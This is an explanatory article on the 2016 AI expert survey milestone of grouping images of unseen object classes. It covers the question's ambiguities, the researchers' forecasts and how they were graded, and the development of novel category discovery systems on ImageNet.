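# The AI expert survey milestone of grouping images of unseen object classes

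## What the survey question asks

Grouping images of unseen object classes is one of 32 narrow tasks in the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, in which machine learning researchers forecast when AI would be able to do various tasks. The system first learns from photographs that people have labelled with the kind of object they show. It then has to sort photographs of entirely different kinds of object, putting pictures of the same kind together. He, Liu and Han (2025), in *Category Discovery*, compare this to a child who has learned to tell dogs from cats and can then readily tell birds from elephants.

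Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, that studies how AI may develop, ran the survey with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 researchers took part between 3 May and 28 June 2016. All had published at the previous year's NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Each researcher saw four randomly chosen tasks out of 32, and 29 considered this one. Grace and her colleagues asked new samples of researchers the same question in 2022 and 2023.

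### The wording, and what "feasible" means

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists the item under the short name "Class". The full text is two sentences long. The first requires a system to "correctly group" pictures of "previously unseen objects" into classes, once it has trained on a "similar" set of labelled images from "completely different classes". The second adds that the classes "should be similar to the ImageNet classes". In AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, several neighbouring items come with examples or references to research papers, but this one has neither.

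Respondents forecast when the task would become "feasible", which the survey team took to mean that "one of the best resourced labs" would need less than a year to do it, if it chose to. Respondents were to ignore whether any lab would choose to. A published system therefore proves that the task is feasible, and it probably already was some months earlier, when the work began. The lack of a published system is much weaker evidence that the task is infeasible, particularly if no well-resourced lab has much reason to attempt it. Levermore (2023), who graded the 2016 forecasts, noted this asymmetry and counted only what labs had publicly achieved, accepting that the count would probably be too low. *atari early*, a blog post about a different item on the list, instead estimated what a well-resourced lab could develop within a year, which is closer to the definition but harder to check. A later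 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), avoided the difficulty by asking researchers to forecast when milestones would be "achieved and made public".

### ImageNet, classification and clustering

ImageNet is a collection of over 14 million photographs that people labelled by hand, using more than 20,000 categories from an existing hierarchy of nouns. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), an annual contest that began in 2010 used a subset of 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million images, and researchers usually mean those 1,000 categories when they say "the ImageNet classes". They are mostly everyday objects and animals. Some are broad and some are very specific. For example, "letter opener" is one class, and many dog breeds have their own classes.

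In ordinary classification, a network trains on labelled images of certain classes and then names the class of new images from the same classes. The network first turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar images close together. A final layer then uses the embedding to compute a score for each class in the training data, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. The ImageNet contest measured top-5 error, the share of images whose true class is not among the network's five highest-scoring classes. The winning entry's error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015.

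The 2015 figure is lower than the error rate measured for a trained person. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) compared the best systems with human annotators who had practised on the classes, and the better annotator had an error rate of 5.1% on a sample of 1,500 images. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) uses that figure as its benchmark for a trained human and concludes that AI passed it in 2015. Five untrained volunteers had a median score of 81% correct. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported an error of 4.94% in February 2015, but cautioned that a better score on this dataset does not make machine vision better than human vision at recognising objects in general. So by the time the survey went out in 2016, naming ImageNet classes that a network had trained on was of little further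 use as a benchmark.

A classifier with 1,000 outputs has no output for a 1,001st class, so it will assign a picture of that class to whichever of the 1,000 scores highest. Its embeddings may still be useful for unseen classes. If training on dogs and kettles has produced embeddings that reflect an object's shape and parts rather than the lighting or background, the embeddings of canoe pictures may also be close together, even though no canoe was in the training data. The remaining step is clustering, which means dividing items into groups by similarity, without predefined groups. In one common method, k-means, the user chooses a number *k* of centre points. The algorithm assigns each embedding to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the embeddings assigned to it, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

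The labels on the training classes are also the system's only evidence that it should sort images by kind of object, and at roughly what level of detail. One could instead sort the photographs consistently by colour, by whether the scene is indoors, or by how many objects are in view, and none of these sortings would be wrong in itself.

### What the wording leaves open

AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* (2016) describes the 32 tasks as "relatively well specified". For this one the description is generous.

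The question sets no threshold for grouping images "correctly", although the survey does set one for some other tasks. On the transcription task, a system must match "a typical human", and on the laundry task, it must match the median employee of a clothing store. The standard for grouping cannot be perfect agreement with the labels, because more than a fifth of ImageNet images contain objects from more than one class, and even a faultless system would disagree with some of the labels. The 5.1% human error rate doesn't provide a threshold either, because it measures how often a person with five guesses and a list of names misses the right name. A person's error rate at grouping unfamiliar objects could be higher or lower.

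The final text also leaves it unclear whether the groups need names. In a draft list of tasks that Grace (2016) published in March of that year, a system trains on half of a dataset such as ImageNet, then separates images of the unseen objects in the other half "into the correct groupings (without the correct labels of course)". That version requires no names, so the task is clustering. The survey team later gave the item short names that suggest different tasks. "Make Novel Categories", in the 2017 paper, suggests a system that forms the classes itself. The label in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reports the 2023 survey, begins "Classify unseen objects into categories", and to most machine learning researchers classifying means assigning images to predefined classes. The full question is the same under both labels.

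Neither version of the question specifies whether the system may know the number of new classes, which would be 500 under Grace's draft if the system trained on 500 of the 1,000 classes. Knowing the number would help a lot. Without it, the system has to decide whether two breeds of terrier make one group or two, and the pictures alone don't determine the answer. Most research on category discovery, the field that works on this problem, assumes the number is known. He and colleagues note that few methods for purely new classes try to estimate it.

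The question's most important gap is that it leaves unclear what counts as "previously unseen". Suppose a system trains on labelled images of 500 classes together with unlabelled images of the other 500, and then groups those same unlabelled images. It has already seen the objects in the new classes, though without labels. He and colleagues report that most category discovery methods work this way. Strictly speaking, the condition about "completely different classes" applies only to the labelled dataset, and the survey team did not write that a system may train *only* on that dataset. They did write "only" in the item on Go, to limit a system to as many practice games as a human champion has played. One can argue from this that other training is allowed, including the kind that produced CLIP, a model that learned from images paired with text. But the condition would have little point if a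 system could first see the new classes in other training. This second argument seems the better guide to what the survey team meant, but it does not show how the 29 respondents understood the question.

A smaller tension is between "similar" and "completely different". A random split of ImageNet's classes puts some dog breeds on each side, so the new classes have close relatives among the old ones. Grace's draft plainly permits such a split, but a strict reader of the final wording might not count two breeds of dog as completely different classes. The split also makes the task easier, because features that separate one pair of breeds tend to help separate others.

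The next item on the survey's list, on one-shot learning, is specified more tightly than the grouping task. The system sees one labelled image of a new object, such as a platypus, and may also use labelled images of other objects. It must then recognise the new object in real-world scenes "to the extent that a typical human can", in a wide variety of settings. The grouping task is harder in one respect, because the system gets no labelled example of the new classes. It is easier in others, because the system can compare many images of the new classes with one another, the pictures resemble those it trained on, and there is no human standard for it to reach. The two tasks therefore differ enough that success at either does not imply success at the other.

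### Scoring a grouping

Because the groups have no names, one cannot simply count how many images carry the right label. Researchers use clustering accuracy instead, which pairs each group with one true class in whatever way gives the best score:

$$\text{ACC} = \max_{p} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = p(\hat{y}_i)\}$$

Here *N* is the number of images, *yᵢ* is the true class of image *i*, and *ŷᵢ* is the group the system put it in. The function *p* matches groups to classes one-to-one, and the term in braces is 1 when the matched class is the true one and 0 otherwise. The examiner uses the true labels only at this stage, and the system never uses them.

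Take 12 images, four each of classes A, B and C, which a system has sorted into three groups:

| | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Group 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

There are six ways to match the three groups to the three classes. Pairing group 1 with A, group 2 with B and group 3 with C places 4 + 3 + 4 = 11 images correctly. Swapping the classes for groups 1 and 2 gives 1 + 0 + 4 = 5, and the other four matchings do worse. The clustering accuracy is therefore 11/12, or about 92%. With hundreds of classes there are too many matchings to try, so researchers use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best one directly.

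The one-to-one rule makes the measure sensitive to the number of groups. *Deep Image Category Discovery using a Transferred Similarity Function* (2016) explains that when a system makes more groups than there are classes, some groups go unmatched, and every image in them counts as an error. If the system above had split the four images of class C into two pairs, only one pair could match C, and the score would drop to 9/12, even though the split would not mix any classes. If it had instead merged groups 1 and 2, the score would be 8/12. A system that knows the right number of classes avoids much of this loss, so scores with and without that knowledge are not comparable.

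### Three readings

The milestone has at least three reasonable readings because the question does not fully specify what the system may have before the test.

| | Loose reading | Benchmark reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images of the new classes | No | No | No |
| Labelled training on entirely different classes | Optional | Required | Required |
| Names of the new classes | Allowed | No | No |
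| Unlabelled images of the new classes in training | Allowed | Allowed | No |
| Number of new classes | Allowed | Allowed | No |

The loose reading accepts any system that sorts images of classes for which it had no labelled examples, even if it is given the list of class names. This reading stretches the word "group" and ignores the clause about training, but people do read the item this way. *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander's essay grading the survey's forecasts, shortens the item to "Group previously unknown objects into classes" and leaves out what the system trained on.

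The benchmark reading requires the system to train on labelled images of some classes and then group images of others. This follows the usual tests in category discovery and keeps both halves of the survey's sentence. The strict reading also requires that the system has had no exposure to the new classes before the test, including in unlabelled pictures or captions, and that it works out the number of classes itself. Grace's draft slightly supports the strict reading on prior exposure, since the system there finishes training before it takes up the other half of the images. The draft doesn't specify whether the system must work out the number of classes.

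A system that satisfies the strict reading also satisfies the other two, so if the required accuracy is the same, the loose reading is met no later than the strict one. None of the readings specifies that accuracy. A claim that a system has reached the milestone therefore needs to include the system's accuracy and the number of classes it was tested on, because 90% accuracy is much harder to reach on 500 classes than on ten.

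## What researchers forecast in 2016, 2022 and 2023

In 2016, researchers expected the grouping task to become feasible sooner than most of the other 31 tasks. Answers from the same 29 people give a 50% chance that it would be feasible by the end of 2020, by late 2023 or by the middle of 2026, depending on how the survey team asked the question and how one combines the answers.

### Two ways of asking

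The survey team emailed 1,634 conference authors, offering a financial reward, and 21% responded. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the invitation did not mention the survey's subject, to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views. Respondents had fewer citations and fewer years in the field (8.6 against 11.1) than a sample of non-respondents. But neither seniority nor citations predicted a person's forecast of human-level AI, so there is little reason to think these differences skewed the answers on image grouping.

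Each respondent saw one of two versions of the question. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the team named a probability and asked for a number of years. In the fixed-years framing, it named a number of years and asked for a probability. AI Impacts lists the median answers for every task. For this one, counting from the middle of 2016, they are:

| Framing | Chance that the task is feasible | Within | By about |
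|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 10% | 2 years | mid-2018 |
| Fixed probabilities | 50% | 4.5 years | end of 2020 |
| Fixed probabilities | 90% | 6.5 years | end of 2022 |
| Fixed years | 50% | 10 years | mid-2026 |
| Fixed years | 75% | 20 years | mid-2036 |
| Fixed years | 99% | 50 years | mid-2066 |

The framing alone moves the even-odds date by five and a half years, and the gap is wider at higher probabilities. The first group's median answer was a 90% chance by the end of 2022, while the second group's was only a 75% chance by 2036. The framing also changes the item's rank among the tasks. Under fixed probabilities, it has the third-earliest even-odds date, after winning the World Series of Poker and beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds. Under fixed years, seven tasks have a higher median chance of being feasible within ten years, and eight others tie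 with it.

The two versions are logically equivalent. In both, respondents give points on a single curve showing how the probability that the task is feasible rises over time, so a person with a settled view would give the same curve either way. Alexander uses this item to show that the respondents' answers depended on the version. He thinks many of them had never considered such questions before and made up an opinion on the spot, which left them easily influenced by small changes in wording.

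Chance may account for part of the gap. If the 29 respondents split about evenly, each median comes from about 15 people, and replacing two or three of them could have shifted it noticeably. But the direction of the gap fits a wider pattern, since AI Impacts found that forecasts for most tasks and occupations were later when respondents were asked about fixed years. Levermore thinks the team overstated how consistent this pattern is. He compared ten tasks at the ten-year mark and found that the fixed-years forecast was later for five, the same for three and earlier for two.

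The format may also have played a part. The shortest period in the fixed-years version was ten years, so anyone who expected the task within four or five years had to give a probability close to 100%, which people may be reluctant to do. However, the median for Angry Birds was 90%, so they were not always reluctant.

### From 29 answers to one date

The survey team knew of no good evidence about which framing gives more accurate forecasts, so it combined them. The combined forecast for this milestone was 7.4 years, or late 2023.

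The first step was to turn each person's three answers into a full curve. Every answer, in either framing, pairs a number of years with a probability, so it is a point on a graph. The team used the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero and rise towards 1:

$$F_i(t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k_i)} \int_0^{t/\theta_i} x^{k_i - 1} e^{-x}\, dx$$

Here *Fᵢ(t)* is the probability, according to respondent *i*, that the task will be feasible within *t* years. The number *kᵢ* controls the shape of the curve, *θᵢ* stretches it along the time axis, and *Γ(kᵢ)* is a constant that makes the curve level off at 1. For each respondent, the team chose the *kᵢ* and *θᵢ* that minimised the sum of the squared vertical distances between the curve and the three points. Next it averaged the heights of everyone's curves at each date:

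$$\bar{F}(t) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

The reported figure is the time at which this average curve, the aggregate forecast, reaches 50%.

An example with two imaginary respondents shows how this differs from averaging dates. Suppose one gives the three fixed-probabilities medians in the table and the other gives the three fixed-years medians. The second person's curve is close to the simplest gamma curve, in which the remaining doubt halves every ten years, and the first person's is much steeper. After about 5.3 years, the first curve has reached roughly 70% and the second roughly 30%, so their average is 50%. Averaging the dates at which each person reaches 50% gives 7.25 years, but by then the first person is more than 90% sure and the average of the two curves is well above 50%. The real group's figure of 7.4 years is about two years later than this pair's 5.3, so many of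 the 29 must have had curves that rose more slowly than these two.

A median of answers would also have treated extreme views differently, because it uses only the middle person's date and ignores how far away the other dates are and how sure people were of them. The average curve includes everyone's doubts but limits each person's effect. A respondent who thinks the task will never be feasible contributes a curve that stays at zero, which lowers the average by at most 1/29, or about 3.4 percentage points. The paper's table labels its figures "median (years)", but Grace cautions, in notes that AI Impacts published, that "median" there means the 50% point of the averaged distribution. The 7.4-year figure is therefore not the typical respondent's answer, and it may not match any respondent's answer.

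The milestone appears in that table but not in the paper's main chart of forecasts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* explains that the chart shows only milestones that a short label could describe accurately.

### The repeats

AI Impacts asked the question again between 12 June and 3 August 2022. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) sampled the same two conferences and received 738 responses, some of them partial, from about 4,271 authors. The summary of results does not cover the narrow tasks, but the anonymised answers are public. Alexander gives 2025, three years after the survey, as the median date for a 50% chance of reaching this milestone. His date for the 2016 respondents is 2020.5, which is 4.5 years added to 2016. The forecast date therefore moved 4.5 years later in the six years between the surveys.

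The third survey ran in October 2023 and was much larger. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 2,778 responses from authors at six publication venues, a response rate of 15%. Each task received around 250 estimates, compared with 29 for this one in 2016, so chance should affect the result much less.

In their paper on the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues show the 2022 and 2023 aggregate forecasts for this milestone only as dots on a chart marked at five-year intervals, so exact figures would have to come from the public data. Their text names the six tasks that respondents expected to take longer than ten years. This milestone isn't one of them, so the date by which respondents gave it a 50% chance was no later than 2033.

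The forecast date for this task appears to have moved slightly later between the two surveys, which were conducted before and after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. According to the text, 21 of the 32 tasks moved earlier and 11 later. The chart orders the tasks by how much earlier their dates became, and counting along it puts this one among the 11, close to the dividing line. A statistical test in the appendix compares the 50% answers from the two years after discarding the most extreme ones. The averages for this task differ by 0.23 years, which chance could easily produce (p = 0.81), while those for human-level AI differ by about 12.5 years.

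Zhang and colleagues also surveyed machine learning researchers in 2019 for *Forecasting AI Progress*, but AI Impacts warns that much of their data is not directly comparable with the other surveys because they changed many of the questions.

The later dates are weak evidence of whether anyone had reached the milestone by 2022 or 2023. Grace and colleagues kept every task from 2016 whether or not they thought AI could already do it, and the question asks only when the task will be feasible. A respondent who believed the task was already feasible could answer zero years, and Alexander notes that a few respondents did this for some tasks. Others may have taken the question's presence on the list as a sign that the task was still undone. Some may not have known the research, since the survey assigned tasks at random and many authors at these conferences do not work on vision. Some could have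 known it well and judged that existing systems fell short of grouping "correctly". The published figures can't separate these groups.

Alexander favours a less flattering explanation. He suspects that respondents pick a number of years that sounds right for the task's difficulty, and give much the same number whenever they are asked. In his clearest example, the median respondent in 2022 expected the poker milestone in 2027, although an AI called Pluribus had beaten professional players, including a World Series of Poker champion, in 2019. To test whether such items were unfair trick questions, he looked at five tasks that, in his judgement, ChatGPT achieved about three months after the survey closed. Respondents could not have known those answers from the literature, and their median forecasts were still between four and ten years.

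This is good evidence that the 2022 respondents forecast language tasks poorly, but weaker evidence about image grouping, where the forecast did come closer, from 4.5 years away to three. In the journal version of their paper, Grace and colleagues report a similar drift for the series as a whole. Of the 18 tasks they compared with the 2016 forecasts, 15 had moved to later dates.

### Levermore's scoring

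In March 2023 Levermore, of the research group Rethink Priorities, judged that AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15. In his table, he marked the grouping task as achieved and the one-shot task beside it as not achieved. He put his reasons in a separate appendix, so in the post he doesn't name a system that grouped images well enough or state how accurate it would have to be.

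He measured the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability that someone gave an event and what happened, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it did not:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} (f_j - o_j)^2$$

Lower scores are better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, and picking probabilities at random averages 0.33. The experts scored 0.21. The first version of the post gave their score as 0.19, but Levermore changed his verdicts on StarCraft and on explaining game moves two days later. He notes the change in the copy on the forum LessWrong, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023).

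To get a probability for each task, Levermore subtracted one year from the 6.5 years since the survey, because the definition of "feasible" allows a lab one year. He then rounded down to the nearest probability for which the median respondent had given a date. For image grouping, 5.5 years is halfway between the 50% date (4.5 years) and the 90% date (6.5 years), so the rule gives 50%. With the milestone counted as met, the squared error is (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25. Linear interpolation between the two dates would give 70% and a squared error of 0.09. Levermore acknowledges that rounding down penalises the experts.

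A forecast of 50% has the same squared error whether the event happens or not, so Levermore's verdict on this milestone doesn't affect the experts' score of 0.21. He scored only the fixed-probabilities answers, because none of the fixed-years dates had arrived. The first of those dates passed in mid-2026, but the median forecast for it was also 50%, so its squared error doesn't depend on the verdict either.

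The verdict does affect Levermore's test of whether the experts were too optimistic or too pessimistic. He recalculated the score with every date 1.5 times sooner, which gave 0.29, and 1.5 times later, which gave 0.27. Under his rounding rule, image grouping gets a probability of 90% in the sooner version, for an error of 0.01, and 10% in the later version, for an error of 0.81. Reversing the verdict would swap those errors. Averaged over 32 tasks, the swap would make the first score worse by 0.025 and the second better by the same amount. The experts' actual forecasts would still score better than both.

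Levermore calls his judgements "a little subjective", and readers challenged several of them. The longest exchange on LessWrong concerns the high-school essay, which he had marked as not achieved although teachers were already complaining about ChatGPT. He replied that he could find no essay written entirely by ChatGPT that had earned high marks. He also had ChatGPT write one about the whaling industry, and a friend who teaches history gave it 5 out of 9. He later agreed that GPT-4 probably met the standard but did not revise the post.

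Alexander disputed a handful of Levermore's other verdicts, but his essay also counts the grouping task as achieved, and dates it to 2021. Levermore thanks Alexander for comments on a draft, so their two verdicts are not independent. Alexander complained that the 2022 respondents had forecast that AI was still years away from tasks it could already do. Levermore agreed that many of those forecasts looked bad if his own verdicts were right.

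In that discussion, Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts objected that language models had already seen sorting programs in their training data, whereas the survey's Python task describes a system "given only" a specification and some examples of sorted lists. Levermore answered that "given" refers to what the system receives when someone sets it the task, not what it trained on. If he read the grouping question the same way, he would have accepted systems with very broad earlier training. The comparison is loose, though, because the grouping question itself sets a condition on training.

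## Systems trained on some classes and tested on grouping others

When the survey went out in 2016, researchers were already training networks on half of a dataset's classes and clustering images from the other half. Over the next five years, the accuracy of such systems at clustering sets of 30 unseen ImageNet classes rose from about 74% to about 89%, though scores are lower on harder tests.

### Deep metric learning

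The early work belongs to deep metric learning, which trains a network to place images of the same class close together and images of different classes far apart. One common version penalises each pair of training images by

$$y D^2 + (1-y)\,\max(0,\ \alpha - D)^2$$

where *D* is the distance between the two embeddings and *y* is 1 if the images share a class and 0 if they don't. A same-class pair costs more the further apart it is. A different-class pair costs something only if it is closer than a chosen margin, *α*. Nothing in the formula refers to a particular class, so one can also measure distances between images of classes that were not in the training data.

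*Deep Metric Learning via Lifted Structured Feature Embedding* (Song, Xiang and colleagues, 2015) improved on this about six months before the survey opened. Its method compares all the images in a training batch and concentrates on images from different classes that are wrongly close together. Song and colleagues trained on 100 bird species and clustered photographs of another 100. They did the same with car models (98 for training and 98 for testing) and eBay products (11,318 for training and 11,316 for testing). They gave the clustering algorithm the true number of classes. They measured F1 and normalised mutual information rather than clustering accuracy, and plotted the scores as curves. Their method beat the older ones at every embedding size they tried.

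These classes differ a lot from ImageNet's. The bird dataset contains only birds, so the network has to learn finer distinctions than most ImageNet classes require, but it can also reuse what it learned about beaks and wings. The product classes have about five pictures each, whereas ImageNet classes have around a thousand. The networks were also pretrained on labelled ImageNet images, which include birds and cars, so the "new" classes were not entirely new. A respondent who knew this work in 2016 would have had good reason to expect the milestone soon, but could not have shown that it had already been met.

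### From pairs of images to groups

Hsu, Lv and Kira (2017), in *Learning to cluster in order to transfer across domains and tasks*, applied this approach to ImageNet. They trained their system on the labelled classes to judge whether two pictures show the same kind of thing, because that judgement might carry over to new classes.

Hsu and colleagues first train a network on pairs of images. The network turns each image in a batch into a list of features, joins the lists for every possible pair, and gives the probability that the two images share a class. The class labels provide the correct answers for training. They then freeze the network and apply it to unlabelled images of new classes, treating any pair with a probability above 50% as the same class.

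On new ImageNet classes, about 81% of the pairs it marked as "same" shared a class, compared with about 3% for random guessing. It found only 66% of the same-class pairs. The images cannot be grouped simply by linking every pair marked "same", because a single wrong link would merge two classes.

A separate clustering network handles the noise. For each image, it outputs a probability for each of *k* groups, which have no meaning before training. Training makes the probabilities for two images more similar if the pair network marked the images "same" and less similar if it marked them "different". Hsu and colleagues suggest that this works despite the pair network's errors because wrong pairs tend to cancel out or be outweighed by correct ones in the same batch.

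In a follow-up, Hsu, Lv and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-class Classification without Multi-class Labels*, replaced the original loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, with a simpler one. For images *i* and *j* it is:

$$L_{ij} = -\,s \log(p_i \cdot p_j) - (1-s)\log(1 - p_i \cdot p_j)$$

Here *s* is 1 for a pair marked "same" and 0 for a pair marked "different", and *pᵢ* is the list of group probabilities for image *i*. The product *pᵢ · pⱼ* multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. It is the probability of drawing the same group for both images when each draw uses that image's own probabilities.

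Suppose there are three groups, and two images have the lists (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The product is 0.56 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.59. If the pair network marked them "same", the loss is −log 0.59, or about 0.53, and training reduces it by raising the first group's probability in both lists. If it marked them "different", the loss is −log 0.41, or about 0.89, and training moves one of the images towards another group.

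For the ImageNet test, Hsu and colleagues used an existing random split of the 1,000 classes into 882 and 118. They trained the system on labelled images of the 882 classes, then tested it on three random sets of 30 classes drawn from the other 118. Each set had about 39,000 images. With 30 groups to fill, the system scored an average of 73.8% across the three sets.

That result is less impressive than it looks, because k-means scored 71.9% on the features of an ordinary classifier trained on the same 882 classes. Nearly all of the performance came from the features, and the pairwise method added two points. Features also explain most of the gap in a test on handwritten characters from unfamiliar alphabets. The clustering network scored 82.4% and k-means on raw images only 21.7%, but in later work by another group, k-means reached 77.2% on features learned from other alphabets.

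The pairwise method has a much bigger advantage when the system does not know the number of classes. Hsu and colleagues simulated this by allowing 100 groups for the 30 classes. K-means fell to 34.5% because it tends to use all the groups, which splits the classes. The clustering network, which can leave groups nearly empty, scored 65.2%. With the simpler loss, the scores were 74.4% for 30 groups and 71.5% for 100.

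### Later systems on the same test

Three later systems were evaluated on the same test. They used the same size of network, a ResNet-18, and also started from features learned only from labelled classes.

In *Learning to Discover Novel Visual Categories via Deep Transfer Clustering*, Han, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2019) begin with k-means and then adjust the network's features. The network gives each image a probability of belonging to each group, based on the image's distance from the group's centre. The system squares these probabilities, corrects for group size, and trains the network to match the result. An image with probabilities of 60% and 40% for two equally large groups gets targets of about 69% and 31%. Repeating this gradually makes the groups more distinct.

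AutoNovel, from *Automatically Discovering and Learning New Visual Categories with Ranking Statistics* (Han, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2020), pairs images by comparing their embeddings directly, without a separate pair network. It treats two images as a same-class pair if the five largest numbers in each embedding are in the same five positions, and uses the result in a pairwise loss of the form given above. The pairings change as the embeddings improve. Meanwhile, the network keeps training on the labelled classes so that it can still recognise them.

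*A Unified Objective for Novel Class Discovery* (Fini, Sangineto and colleagues, 2021) introduced UNO, which drops pairs. Its single network has an output for each labelled class and each new group. The system makes two altered copies of each unlabelled image by cropping and recolouring it, then uses the group assigned to one copy as the training label for the other. The network could satisfy this rule by putting every image in the same group, so UNO also spreads the images in each batch evenly over the groups.

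| System | Year | Clustering accuracy, 30 new ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| K-means on features from the labelled classes | – | 71.9% |
| Pair network and clustering network | 2017 | 73.8% |
| The same with the simpler loss | 2019 | 74.4% |
| Deep transfer clustering | 2019 | 78.3% |
| AutoNovel | 2020 | 82.5% |
| UNO | 2021 | 89.2% |

UNO's figure is an average over several sets of outputs, and the set with the lowest training loss scored 90.6%. The error rate fell from 26% to about 11% in four years, without a larger network. Some of UNO's gain may come from the even spread, which suits ImageNet because its classes are roughly equal in size. UNO would probably do worse on classes of very unequal size, such as 2,000 photographs of kettles and 20 of canoes.

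The test is also relatively easy because it has 882 labelled classes and only 30 new ones. Fini and colleagues tried other proportions on CIFAR-100, a dataset of tiny images in 100 classes. UNO scored 84.5% with 80 labelled classes and 20 new ones, but only 52.8% with 50 of each. They attribute the drop to having more groups to confuse and fewer labelled classes from which to learn good features, and conclude that such systems are not yet ready for practical use. An even split of ImageNet, as in Grace's draft, would also have more new classes and fewer labelled ones, so UNO's 89% on 30 classes is a poor guide to how it would do on that split.

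### When seen and unseen classes are mixed

All of these systems are designed on the assumption that every image they sort belongs to a new class. Someone with a real collection of photographs rarely knows this. *Generalized Category Discovery* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposed a harder problem, in which the unlabelled images come from both seen and unseen classes and the number of classes may be unknown.

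Vaze and colleagues' main ImageNet test, ImageNet-100, uses 100 randomly chosen classes. The system gets labels for half the images in 50 of them. It must then group the remaining 95,300 images, which come from all 100 classes. They start with a network trained by DINO, a method that learns features from images without any labels. They fine-tune it to produce similar features for altered copies of the same image, and for labelled images of the same class. Then they run a version of k-means that keeps each labelled image in its own class's group. They also adapt AutoNovel and UNO to the new problem, using the same DINO network.

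| System, given the number of classes | All | Seen classes | Unseen classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means on DINO features | 72.7% | 75.5% | 71.3% |
| AutoNovel, adapted | 37.1% | 61.6% | 24.8% |
| UNO, adapted | 70.3% | 95.0% | 57.9% |
| Vaze and colleagues | 74.1% | 89.8% | 66.3% |

In the last column, plain k-means, which uses no labels, did better on the unseen classes than any system that learned from the labelled ones. The labels mostly helped the systems recognise the classes they came from. This fits poorly with the milestone's premise that labelled training on other classes makes the grouping possible. The pattern isn't general, though, since on CIFAR-100 the full method raised the score on unseen classes from 50.8% to 66.5%.

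Recent systems have passed the k-means figure. *Semantic Mismapping in Generalized Category Discovery* (2026) adds a component to several existing systems that use DINO features. On ImageNet-100, it raises the score of one of these systems, LegoGCD, on unseen classes from 77.8% to 79.9%. With the component, LegoGCD scores 94.9% on seen classes and 84.9% overall. The paper also compares two scoring methods, in case one inflates the results, and they give identical results on ImageNet-100.

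Figures from different papers are hard to compare, however. *ReLKD* (2025) lists LegoGCD at only 73.5% overall and 62.4% on unseen classes, and the best unseen-class score among the older systems in its table is 67.9%, for SimGCD. A gap of ten points or more for the same method suggests that it was tested under different conditions in the two papers. Comparisons within one paper are more reliable, and they show small gains. *SIEFormer* (2026) improves on an earlier system, SPTNet, by 1.2 points on the unseen classes of ImageNet-100, and also reports consistent improvements on the full 1,000-class ImageNet.

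### Removing the extra help

The ImageNet-100 systems benefited from DINO's earlier training on unlabelled pictures of the 50 "unseen" classes, which the benchmark reading allows but the strict reading forbids.

AutoNovel shows how much this kind of exposure can matter. On three datasets of small images, it normally begins by learning without labels from all the images, including those of the new classes. When Han and colleagues removed that stage, accuracy fell from 90.4% to 89.4% on CIFAR-10 and by about six points on CIFAR-100. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits, it fell from 95.0% to 72.9%, perhaps because five labelled digits are too few to teach a network features that suit the other five. On ImageNet, they found no obvious gain from learning without labels, and attributed this to the number and variety of the labelled classes. That is why all the systems in the 30-class comparison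 could start from features learned without images of the new classes.

All of those systems except k-means also train on the unlabelled images they have to sort. UNO does not seem to just memorise them. When Fini and colleagues tested it on fresh images of the same new classes, its best outputs scored only about one point lower, falling from 96.1% to 95.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 52.9% to 52.0% with 50 new classes of CIFAR-100.

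Whether this later training breaks the strict reading depends on when the test starts. If it starts when the system receives the new images, adjusting to them is part of taking the test, and even k-means has to process all the images before it can place its centres. If the network has to stay fixed once it receives the images, only the k-means result of 71.9% still counts.

The other help is the number of classes, which deep transfer clustering can estimate by using some labelled classes as a probe. In the ImageNet test, Han and colleagues trained the network on 800 classes and held back 82. They mixed images of the 82 with the unlabelled ones and ran k-means repeatedly with different numbers of groups. They fixed the images of most of the 82 classes in their correct groups, hid the labels of the rest, and checked how well k-means recovered those classes. They also measured how compact and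 well separated the groups of new images were. To get the estimate, they averaged the numbers of groups that did best on these two checks, then did a final run and discarded very small groups.

For the three sets of 30 new ImageNet classes, the system estimated that there were 34, 31 and 32 classes. By 2019, it had grouped images from these classes with 77.6% accuracy using those estimates and no earlier exposure to the classes. Accuracy was 78.3% when it was given the true number.

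Vaze and colleagues use a simpler version, which picks the number of groups that best recovers the labelled classes. It estimates 109 classes for ImageNet-100, which has 100. It is less accurate when the classes are very similar or uneven in size, estimating 231 for 200 bird species and 520 for 683 plant species.

Both methods assume that the new classes are about as specific as the labelled ones. *Learn to Categorize or Categorize to Learn?* (2023) criticizes the field for never defining "category", but acknowledges that this matters little when the old and new classes are similarly specific. The milestone specifies new classes similar to ImageNet's, so the problem is milder than in a general photo collection.

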